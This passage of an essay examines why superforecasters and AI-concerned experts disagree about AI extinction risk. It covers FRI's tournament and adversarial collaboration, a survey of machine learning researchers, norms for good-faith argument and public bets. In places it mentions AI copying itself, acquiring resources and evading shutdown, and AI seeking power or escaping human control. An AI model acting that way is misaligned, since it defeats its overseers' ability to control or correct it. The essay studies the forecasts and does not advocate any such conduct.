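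Several of these explanations can be true at once. Motivated reasoning is hardest to distinguish from a difference in background views, because in either case people would talk for a long time and barely change their minds.

### The persuasion tournament

FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster. More than 100 superforecasters and experts took part. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. Participants worked together, and FRI gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments.

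*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median estimates for AI. The figures for all causes combined come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with FRI's research director. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
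|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12 percent | 2.13 percent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20 percent | 9 percent |
| Extinction from any cause | 6 percent | 1 percent |

The expert figures for AI come from AI experts only, and the others from experts of every kind. (Karger also gives 6 and 1 percent for extinction by AI alone, but he seems to have been quoting the totals.)

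Neither group persuaded the other much, which is understandable because an incentive to persuade encourages people to argue well but not to change their own minds.

The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear weapons and biological threats, though the difference was largest for AI. According to Karger, people who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for others, perhaps because some people think the world is more fragile than others do. A difference in background views explains this pattern better than anything specific to AI does. The pattern doesn't rule out motives, since someone who studies disasters for a living may have a reason to take all of them seriously.

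The two groups often agreed about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late, but the five-year difference between them hardly explains the eightfold difference between the groups' estimates of extinction risk.

Some participants and readers blamed the disagreement on the tournament itself. One participant, Damien Laird, wrote that teams posted fewer comments over time. Another, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted that he was unprepared to explain why others should take AI seriously, because he had spent so much time among people who already did. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI risk before, and thought that a couple of months, shared with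 a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. If these critics were right, the groups would agree more if they had better opponents and more time.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together to test or explain their disagreement. It published the results in March 2024, followed by an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

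The study had 22 participants. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the "concerned" group, FRI wanted 11 people who knew the subject and would probably give more than 10 percent. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers. Because FRI chose the groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap between them can't be used to estimate how common either opinion is. The skeptics had also heard several months of argument in 2022 without becoming worried, which makes them harder to persuade than most people.

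The skeptics read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

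The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Measured as odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

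Even this small change owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4, which had just come out. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (Another raised his or hers only to correct a typing error.)

At the end, the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone to list the best arguments on both sides. The lists matched fairly well. For instance, the concerned participants knew that the skeptics considered it very hard to kill everyone, and the skeptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody could yet control a very capable AI. But a reader who commented on the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things would have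 to go right for humanity to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe all this as "moderate evidence" in their summary, and "strong evidence" in their conclusion, that poor engagement doesn't explain the disagreement. "Moderate" seems fairer, given that omission and how FRI chose the skeptics. Still, if the two groups had disagreed out of ignorance, 80 hours should have brought them closer together than it did. In the interview, Karger says he has seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

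### Questions that could change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute. The participants and FRI's staff thought of about 250 candidates, most of which should have answers by 2030. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each question, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

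The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15 percent | 31.5 percent | |
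| Chance of catastrophe, as of now | 0.20 percent | 22.9 percent | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR does | 0.22 percent | 30.5 percent | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR doesn't | 0.20 percent | 19.4 percent | 19.2 |

The researchers averaged the two outcomes using a probability of about 22 percent, which lies between Blake's and Yael's. On that basis, the answer should narrow the gap by about 5 percent, or a little over one point.

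The predicted 5 percent narrowing arises only because Blake thinks the event less likely than Yael does, so the compromise figure gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure her. Weighted by the 31.5 percent probability she gives the event, Yael's two conditional estimates average out to the 22.9 percent she already believes, as probability theory requires. If she and Blake had agreed on how likely the event was, the average gap in percentage points would have stayed the same however open-minded they were, so the 5 percent does not measure stubbornness. The actual answer could change the gap much more than the average suggests. A negative finding would narrow it by 3.5 points, and a positive one would widen it by 7.6.

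The median skeptic gave METR's finding only a 1 percent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. Expecting many such jumps would contradict a starting estimate of 0.1 percent, so a low estimate will make almost any crux look unimportant on average, even to someone who would take the evidence seriously.

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people who already agreed with them would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction by AI at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates. If the researchers did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6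 percent, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for a good reason, though loyalty to their own side could also explain the result.

Neither faster growth in the American economy nor compulsory testing of AI systems before release would change the median person's view of AI risk in either group, though both are popular topics. People who argue about them may be avoiding the main disagreement without realizing it.

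It isn't clear that people can predict how they would react to new evidence. One question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 37 percent. After an hour's thought, the figure was 17 percent, which is lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say new policies would not affect their estimates much, yet some then lowered them because politicians had started paying attention. FRI had to discard 13 forecasts, about 2 percent of the total, because they contradicted each other. Because there were only 22 participants, most of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance.

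### The next thousand years

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90 percent and the concerned group put it at 88 percent, so the skeptics weren't assuming that AI would stay weak. Many of them thought the last few tasks would take a long time, that robots would lag behind, or that people would decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

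At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and very low average well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6 percent | 35 percent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12 percent | 3 percent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20 percent | 1 percent |
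| At any time before 3023 | 30 percent | 40 percent |

The concerned participants and the skeptics differ mostly about timing. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said this would never happen.

The wording of the question therefore accounts for part of the disagreement. The groups' final medians for an existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of about 170, but their medians for any of the bad outcomes by 2100 differ by a factor of less than 5. The first pair of medians alone could give the false impression that the skeptics consider AI harmless. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only some of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned median was 32 percent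 and the skeptical median was 1 percent, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

The groups' near-agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence that they share a view of the danger. Most research on forecasting skill covers events no more than two years away. The list of bad outcomes also includes both extinction and misery, so two people who both say 35 percent may have different outcomes in mind.

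### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from beliefs that aren't about AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about it usually fail. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than them.

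A concerned participant called Teshi in the study described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". The skeptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group lists those that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items. If each thing on the skeptics' list has a one in four chance of going wrong, the chance of disaster is

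0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent

If each thing on the other list has a 95 percent chance of going right, the chance of disaster is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent

The figures are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' initial estimates. Neither calculation contains an error, and someone could make either one without wanting a particular answer. Choosing between them requires a view about whether humanity survives by default, and the skeptics' summary omitted that argument.

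The groups also differed over what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior. One reader of FRI's summary doubted that this was a real difference in worldview. If the concerned group trusts long arguments only when they are about AI, the reader wrote, that may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, because there is no precedent. The study covered only AI, so it can't settle this. FRI would like to know whether the same people reason the same way in other debates. That would be a good test of whether they are applying a general rule or making an exception for AI.

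Members of the same group disagreed with one another. All 22 participants considered whether an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be more or less likely if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten thought it would be more likely, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups had members on each side. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

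### What AI researchers know about safety research

Unlike FRI's skeptics, many people who build AI have not studied the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in which Field also took part. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and people with strong opinions may have been the most likely to do so.

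About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, although the idea is central to the argument that AI might seek power. Only 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. More people knew about the alignment problem, which 47 percent said they knew well or fairly well.

People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Greater familiarity with instrumental convergence was associated with less agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for only about 5 percent of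 the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but knowledge and worry would also be correlated if people who were already worried went looking for the research. Even a few safety researchers could strengthen the correlation, because they learn AI safety terms at work and most of them chose the work because they were worried. Field's survey seems to have included only seven, since all nine of their average ratings are consistent with exactly that number of respondents. Worried people also wrote most of the literature the terms come from, so a vocabulary test partly measures who belongs to that community. Similarly, a survey of Christian theological terms would probably find that people who knew more of them were more likely to be Christian, but this wouldn't show that not knowing the terms causes atheism.

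An experiment can separate these possibilities, and Field included a small one. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for learning a subject. FRI's skeptics are better evidence that knowledge alone doesn't produce concern, but FRI chose them partly because they were skeptical.

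People can also be concerned about a risk they don't consider likely. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least one in five agreed with both statements. They may think, as some of FRI's skeptics did, that a small chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about.

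Field based the survey's statements on interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with around 100 AI experts in 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the experts what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements that respondents could accept or reject. Some concerned whether human-level AI is too far off to worry about, whether AI will remain a tool without goals of its own, and whether people can simply switch it off.

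We would expect these objections both from someone who wanted the argument to fail and from an honest engineer hearing it for the first time. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool without goals has no reason to expect it to resist being switched off, so the same person can raise both objections without searching for excuses. We would learn more from an interview if the interviewer answered the objection and then asked whether the expert's estimate had changed.

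According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. FRI's participants likewise trusted people who reasoned as they did. This preference can protect people from bad arguments, but it also makes it easy for them to go years without hearing a good argument from outside their group.

### What small movements say about motives

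The Forecasting Research Institute lists motivated thinking among the possible reasons its participants converged so little, along with worldviews that are hard to put into words. It didn't measure what participants wanted to be true, so we can't tell from the medians which reason is correct. Suppose people with a fixed conclusion would move this little 90 times in 100, and people with a firm and well-supported worldview would do so 80 times in 100. Someone who initially put the chance of motivated reasoning at 30 percent should then raise it only to about 33 percent after seeing how little participants moved.

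One commenter on FRI's summary thought that suspicion of motivated reasoning should fall mainly on the concerned group, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. The argument has some force, particularly for people whose careers depend on the danger being real. But superforecasters may also enjoy their reputation for not being carried away by dramatic stories. Every concerned participant who changed an estimate lowered it, which we would not expect from people determined to believe in their own importance.

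The skeptics gave AI a 30 percent chance of doing terrible damage within a thousand years, which counts against the simplest accusation, that they just want AI to be harmless. They put most of the danger after 2100, which would fit better with a wish to feel safe in their own lifetimes. It would also fit an honest belief that large changes take centuries.

The skeptics also do not seem to have kept their estimates low to avoid acting on the risk. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high".

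## Rules for disagreeing in good faith

It is more useful to define good faith by conduct than by attitude, because observers can check conduct. By this definition, a person argues in good faith if she holds both sides to one standard, gives the reasons that actually support her view, and will say what would change her mind. Most people think of good faith as an attitude. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning, describes it partly as assuming that you would hold roughly your opponent's beliefs if you had seen what he has seen. That is good advice, but nobody else can check whether you have taken it.

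Someone who badly wants a forecast to be wrong can meet all three conditions. Her wish may still affect which objections occur to her, but other people will be able to find her mistakes. A sincere person can fail to meet the conditions, for instance by giving a reason that she wrongly believes is why she disagrees.

### Restating the opponent's view

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had rules for fair criticism but never wrote them down, according to LSE's *Fair comment in academia* (2017). The philosopher Daniel Dennett reconstructed them from memory. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2014), he recommends them as the best antidote to caricaturing an opponent. EMCrit's *Anatol Rapoport's Rules* lists all four steps.

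1. Restate your opponent's position so well that he says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that most people would dispute.
3. Mention anything you have learned from him.
4. Only then criticize.

The first step would have caught both misreadings in the Alexander–Pinker letters. If Alexander had sent Pinker the sentence "You predicted in 2023 that progress would stop," Pinker could have corrected it before anyone else read it.

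The main objection to Rapoport's first rule is the effort it takes. In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) observes that people almost never follow the rule and that it may often not be worth the trouble. But as someone who spends a lot of time forming quick impressions of debates, he finds it very valuable when a writer does follow it. The writer does the work and strangers get most of the benefit, which may be why people so rarely follow the rule.

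The rule also lets an opponent block criticism indefinitely by rejecting every restatement of his view. A critic can reasonably allow him two rounds of corrections, then publish the restatement with the opponent's remaining objections. Dennett accepts that even a heroic search for a defensible reading can fail. When it does, readers who have seen the search have more reason to trust the criticism.

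### Passing for the other side

In a 2011 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", modeled on Turing's imitation game, to check Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, posing as a liberal. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Readers who guessed at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so a perfect impostor should get about 17 percent of the votes.

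A skeptic about AI and a forecaster who expects superintelligence by 2030 could each try to pass as the other. The test would expose people who have practiced their rebuttals so often that they have forgotten the other side's arguments.

In *Against Ideological Turing Test* (Noahpinion, 2014), the economist Noah Smith objects that people could pass the test by rote. He gives a fluent answer about an axiom of Austrian economics, then admits that he copied it from a website and has no idea what it means. Questions about new developments would make this harder, because someone who has only memorized essays about superintelligence may not know how a believer would interpret a new benchmark result.

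Smith also complains that hardly anyone runs the test properly, and that "you couldn't pass an ideological Turing test" is usually just a taunt. One of his readers pointed to a yearly contest between atheists and Catholics. The law professor Ilya Somin tried an informal version, writing liberal arguments for readers who knew he was a libertarian. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reported that more of them thought he had failed than succeeded. He blamed this partly on their knowing who he was and partly on leaving out much of the aggressive rhetoric.

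Failing an ideological Turing test is weak evidence of dishonesty, because people can fail just by not knowing the other side's views. Caplan expected libertarians to do well because their professors had taught them liberal views, while liberals had to learn libertarian views in their spare time. Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey didn't know what instrumental convergence was, so they would fail however fair-minded they were.

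Caplan also thought that a position is more likely to be right if people who can explain it nearly always agree with it. That inference is weak for AI risk, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the arguments.

### Answering the strongest version

"Steelmanning" means improving an opponent's argument before answering it, which guards against the habit of answering only weak opponents. A critic writes out the premises, replaces the weakest with one that supports the same conclusion and is easier to defend, and answers the revised argument. For example, a skeptic who has rebutted the paperclip story would go on to answer instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on the AI having a silly goal.

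EMCrit compares steelmanning to Rapoport's first step, but in steelmanning the critic judges his own success, whereas in Rapoport's step his opponent does. The critic will tend to repair the argument with premises he finds plausible. A skeptic might try to strengthen the claim that AI will kill everyone by changing it to the claim that AI will cause serious accidents, which is easier to defend but different. He can avoid this by keeping the conclusion the same and asking his opponent whether she would accept the new argument. If many people believe the original argument, he should answer that too.

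### Finding a double crux

People often argue at length for a point that could never have changed the listener's mind. To avoid this, CFAR recommends double crux, in which two people look for a question whose answer would change either person's mind. In its example, one person supports school uniforms because they think uniforms blur the differences between rich and poor students. The other opposes uniforms and thinks they don't. Each would change their mind about uniforms if they turned out to be wrong about this effect, so they agree that this is the question to investigate.

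Suppose Nora and Priya try this on whether AI will soon speed up AI research. They start by defining "speed up". Nora already accepts METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, so they choose a stronger claim, that by the end of 2028 progress at some leading company will reach ten times its historical rate. Priya gives this a 66 percent chance and Nora gives it 17 percent.

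Each then lists her own cruxes before seeing the other's, as CFAR advises. Priya has written that AI will soon do most of the work of research. Nora expects that too, so it can't explain their disagreement. It isn't enough for Priya's conclusion either. A reader of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by two rival groups, asked what would happen if AI did 60 to 70 percent of research tasks and people still supplied the important ideas. If AI does 70 percent of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, then

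speedup = 1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90 percent of the time research takes now. Researchers with less to do could help with the remaining work, which would increase the speedup somewhat. Priya thinks AI will manage this because it will also choose the research questions and need fewer experiments. Nora thinks that waiting for experiments and real-world data will always take much more than a tenth of the time research takes now.

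They turn this into something they could observe. By the end of 2027, will AI agents finish in one month a research project that would take a good human team ten months, using no more computing power? Nora says there is a 10 percent chance and Priya says 80. Both would put the chance of the tenfold speedup at 80 percent if the agents succeed and 10 percent if they fail, which accounts for their starting estimates:

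Nora: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.17

Priya: (0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.66

People who disagree only about how a trial will turn out will agree once they see the result. In the forecasting study, Blake and Yael would still have disagreed strongly after METR's verdict, because they also disagreed about what it would mean.

The last step is to imagine each result and look for excuses to dismiss it. Nora imagines a success and suspects that someone chose an easy project, so they agree that an outsider will pick one at random. Priya imagines a failure and realizes she would blame an outdated model, so they agree to use the best one available on the day of the trial. If Nora still thought that a success would raise her estimate only to 30 percent, the trial wouldn't be her crux, and they would have to look for another.

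Real disagreements are seldom this neat. CFAR mentions people who have something like eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough, so refuting one changes nothing. The method also relies on people knowing why they believe things, which Kunda's research gives good reason to doubt. Both people also have to be willing, and CFAR warns that a suggestion to discuss the underlying reasons for his beliefs will sound like a trap to an opponent who is already angry.

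### Evidence that the practices help

The best evidence is for considering the opposite, a simpler habit that a person can practice alone. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) report in *Considering the opposite* that it corrected the biased ratings of capital punishment research and reduced bias in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite possibility or gave them materials that made that possibility more obvious.

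In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) review later work and call the strategy widely successful. For example, people were less overconfident about trivia after listing reasons why their answers might be wrong. They also estimated things like the weight of a grand piano more accurately when they averaged their own guess with the guess of an imaginary person who disagreed with them.

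One explanation Axt and To discuss is that people split the difference between the two possibilities. That helps if they started out too extreme, but it would also pull Nora away from a well-founded 2 percent. The habit is therefore safer for judging the quality of a study than for choosing a probability.

Other results are less encouraging. In *‘Consider the Opposite’*, van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020) taught the strategy to university students in an experiment with 132 participants. Those who practiced with feedback did better on problems about confirmation bias than those who got no feedback, but not on problems about other biases. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment in which considering the opposite lowered some inflated supplier ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and had no detectable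 effect on others. Even the positive results were significant only by a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided test.

These experiments mostly used short tasks and people with no public position to defend, so they provide little evidence about professional forecasters and critics. There seem to be no controlled tests of Rapoport's rules or steelmanning. CFAR asks readers to send in anecdotes about double crux, and Sabien labels his handbook chapter, *Double Crux*, "Preliminary/tentative". Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration summarized each other's views but barely changed their estimates, so these practices may improve understanding without producing agreement.

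### The joint statement of November 2025

The most public attempt to disagree about AI in good faith came from two groups that published work in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it on November 12. Both sides could veto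 any sentence, so each had to accept the other's account of its position, as Rapoport's first rule requires.

The statement makes 11 points. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides affirmed | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually. Automating part of AI research speeds it up, but not dramatically | Whether normality would end somewhat before strong AGI arrives |
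| Strong AGI within ten years | The world would not be normal | Whether it is likely, and whether a laboratory could build it without long feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing ones within a few years | How much the scores show about real work |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still fail at booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Whether such flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
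| Size of the change | At least as big as the internet | Whether something far bigger will follow quickly |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control them on its own | Whether people could hand over control later, given proof of safety |
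| Transparency and audits | Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems | None stated |
| Government expertise | Governments need people who can track the technology | None stated |
| Spread of AI products | Generally good | None stated |
| A secret intelligence explosion | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether automated research would cause an explosion or run into outside limits |

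Some of this agreement was easy to reach. Both sides believed it "possible" that AI would beat the best humans on every benchmark in companies' latest reports by 2027 or 2028, but people could agree on that whether they thought it 20 percent likely or 80 percent likely. The policy points are more informative because they commit both sides to the same actions despite very different forecasts.

The agreement about dates didn't last. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, so all three could say that it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. Almost exactly a year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group published a forecast that gave AI roughly even odds of matching top experts by the end of 2027. Both sides had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. They may both have been wrong,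 because OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, if it holds up, already makes that expectation look doubtful.

Kapoor and Narayanan met one condition of good faith unusually well by saying what would weaken their case. The statement quotes their view that self-improving AI won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. They then acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They don't say how much more likely, but Nora and Priya could start from that acknowledgment.

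### Talking and writing

Lifland and Kapoor had also agreed to a live online debate, which MacKenzie's *Live Debate* announced for May 6, 2025, six months before the statement appeared. Live conversation is good for finding a crux because a listener can interrupt to say that a point doesn't matter to her, or repeat a question the other person dodged. In letters, the same correction can take weeks, and a writer can quietly skip whatever he can't answer.

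An audience changes debaters' incentives. CFAR describes public political debate as a contest in scoring points and hiding behind ambiguity, and Pinker gave a similar reason for refusing to debate Alexander. Nobody can check a redacted METR estimate or add up an infinite series on stage, so a quick and confident speaker has an advantage regardless of who is right. Writing gives people time to look things up and lets readers compare the exact words later.

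No experiment seems to have compared the two for disputes like these. The joint statement suggests combining them, with a private conversation first and then a text that both sides edit. It may also help to have a third person who tries to work out how the other two are misunderstanding each other and then translates, much like Carlini did. In one version of double crux, whoever is talking least does this.

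### When to mention a motive

Suppose someone is 30 percent confident that an opponent believes what he wants to believe. If she says so every time she is that confident, she will be wrong about seven people out of ten. None of the seven can clear himself by denying it, because a biased person would say the same thing. An accusation of bias helps someone win an argument about as well when her claim is false as when it is true. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a list of norms on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against such methods, which it calls "symmetric weapons".

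Accusations can also divide a field. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes two stereotyped camps, one concerned with present harms such as discrimination and the other with AI escaping human control. Some people in the first camp have called the second camp's concerns racist at root, and some in the second have dismissed the first camp's concerns as a fight over status. Once people have sorted themselves into camps, fewer of them can act as "surprising validators", people in one group who can vouch for an idea from the other. Even plain questions can do damage, as when people worried about rogue AI asked researchers at ethics conferences why they dismissed the risk, and the researchers felt interrogated. People who want to ask critics what would change their minds should probably first say what would change their own.

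But silence can conflict with good faith too. Suppose a skeptic distrusts METR's report because Anthropic controlled the researchers' access, but publicly criticizes only their methods. METR could answer every criticism without changing his mind, because he never stated his true objection. If many people do this, they will argue at length about points that matter to none of them. Tact can also make it harder for readers to check what people said, as when *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* withholds some of its references to protect individuals.

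If a person's suspicion about an opponent's motives affects how far she trusts him, she can say so without claiming to know what he wants. She can point to something that he or a reader can check, such as who pays him or what he promised to count as evidence. "You said in March that this test would convince you, and it hasn't" gives him a specific claim to answer, unlike "You can't bear to be wrong." She should also mention her own interests, since she may have a job or a reputation that depends on the outcome.

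Sometimes a critic need only name an interest that a whole group shares. Some people in the ethics camp want those who warn of extinction to acknowledge that such talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the warnings are right. A forecaster can grant that without admitting to bias. If a critic can check the argument herself, so that her suspicion of bias makes no difference to her assessment, she has no reason to mention it.

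## Bets, dated predictions and track records

People can't easily claim to have expected an outcome all along if they wrote down beforehand what would happen, by what date, and how to check. Turing did this when he named the year, the length of the conversation and the questioner's chance of success. Elon Musk gave only a date when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. His remark led to a public challenge to bet, which Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, rates Musk's prediction "mostly false" but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

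Skeptics can make vague predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a skeptic's list. Its author imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, realized that this wouldn't count without a public record, and published the predictions. One is that nothing particularly scary will happen, beyond the hype-driven scariness of 2025. People who lived through the same year could disagree about whether that came true.

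A bet has the same advantages as a clear prediction, and it also makes insincerity expensive. The stakes imply a probability at which a bettor would expect to break even:

break-even probability = own stake ÷ (own stake + opponent's stake)

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner that inflation-adjusted American output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the stakes as $60,000 from MacAskill's side against $240,000, so his side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. If they believed the chance was 5 percent and bet only to look bold, they would expect to lose $45,000.

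The stakes show only whether each bettor's probability is above or below 20 percent. Someone at 21 percent and someone at 90 percent could both have joined MacAskill, and a bettor may want more than a slight advantage before risking so much money. MacAskill's side would collect its winnings in a world that had just become much richer, where the money might matter less to them.

Refusing a bet is weaker evidence about a forecaster's sincerity than accepting one. A forecaster who gives extinction a 25 percent chance should refuse to bet on it at even odds, and people also refuse because they dislike gambling, can't spare the money or don't trust the other person to pay. Suppose 60 percent of sincere people and 75 percent of insincere people would decline a given bet. An observer who put the chance of insincerity at 30 percent should raise it only to about 35 percent after a refusal.

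People may also refuse a bet because its terms don't match what they said. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager that the economy would stay basically normal through February 2029. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose measures such as unemployment and wages because vague terms like AGI let people move the goalposts. The measures are good, but someone could expect AI to surpass human researchers by February 2029 and still expect factories, hospitals and payrolls to change slowly.

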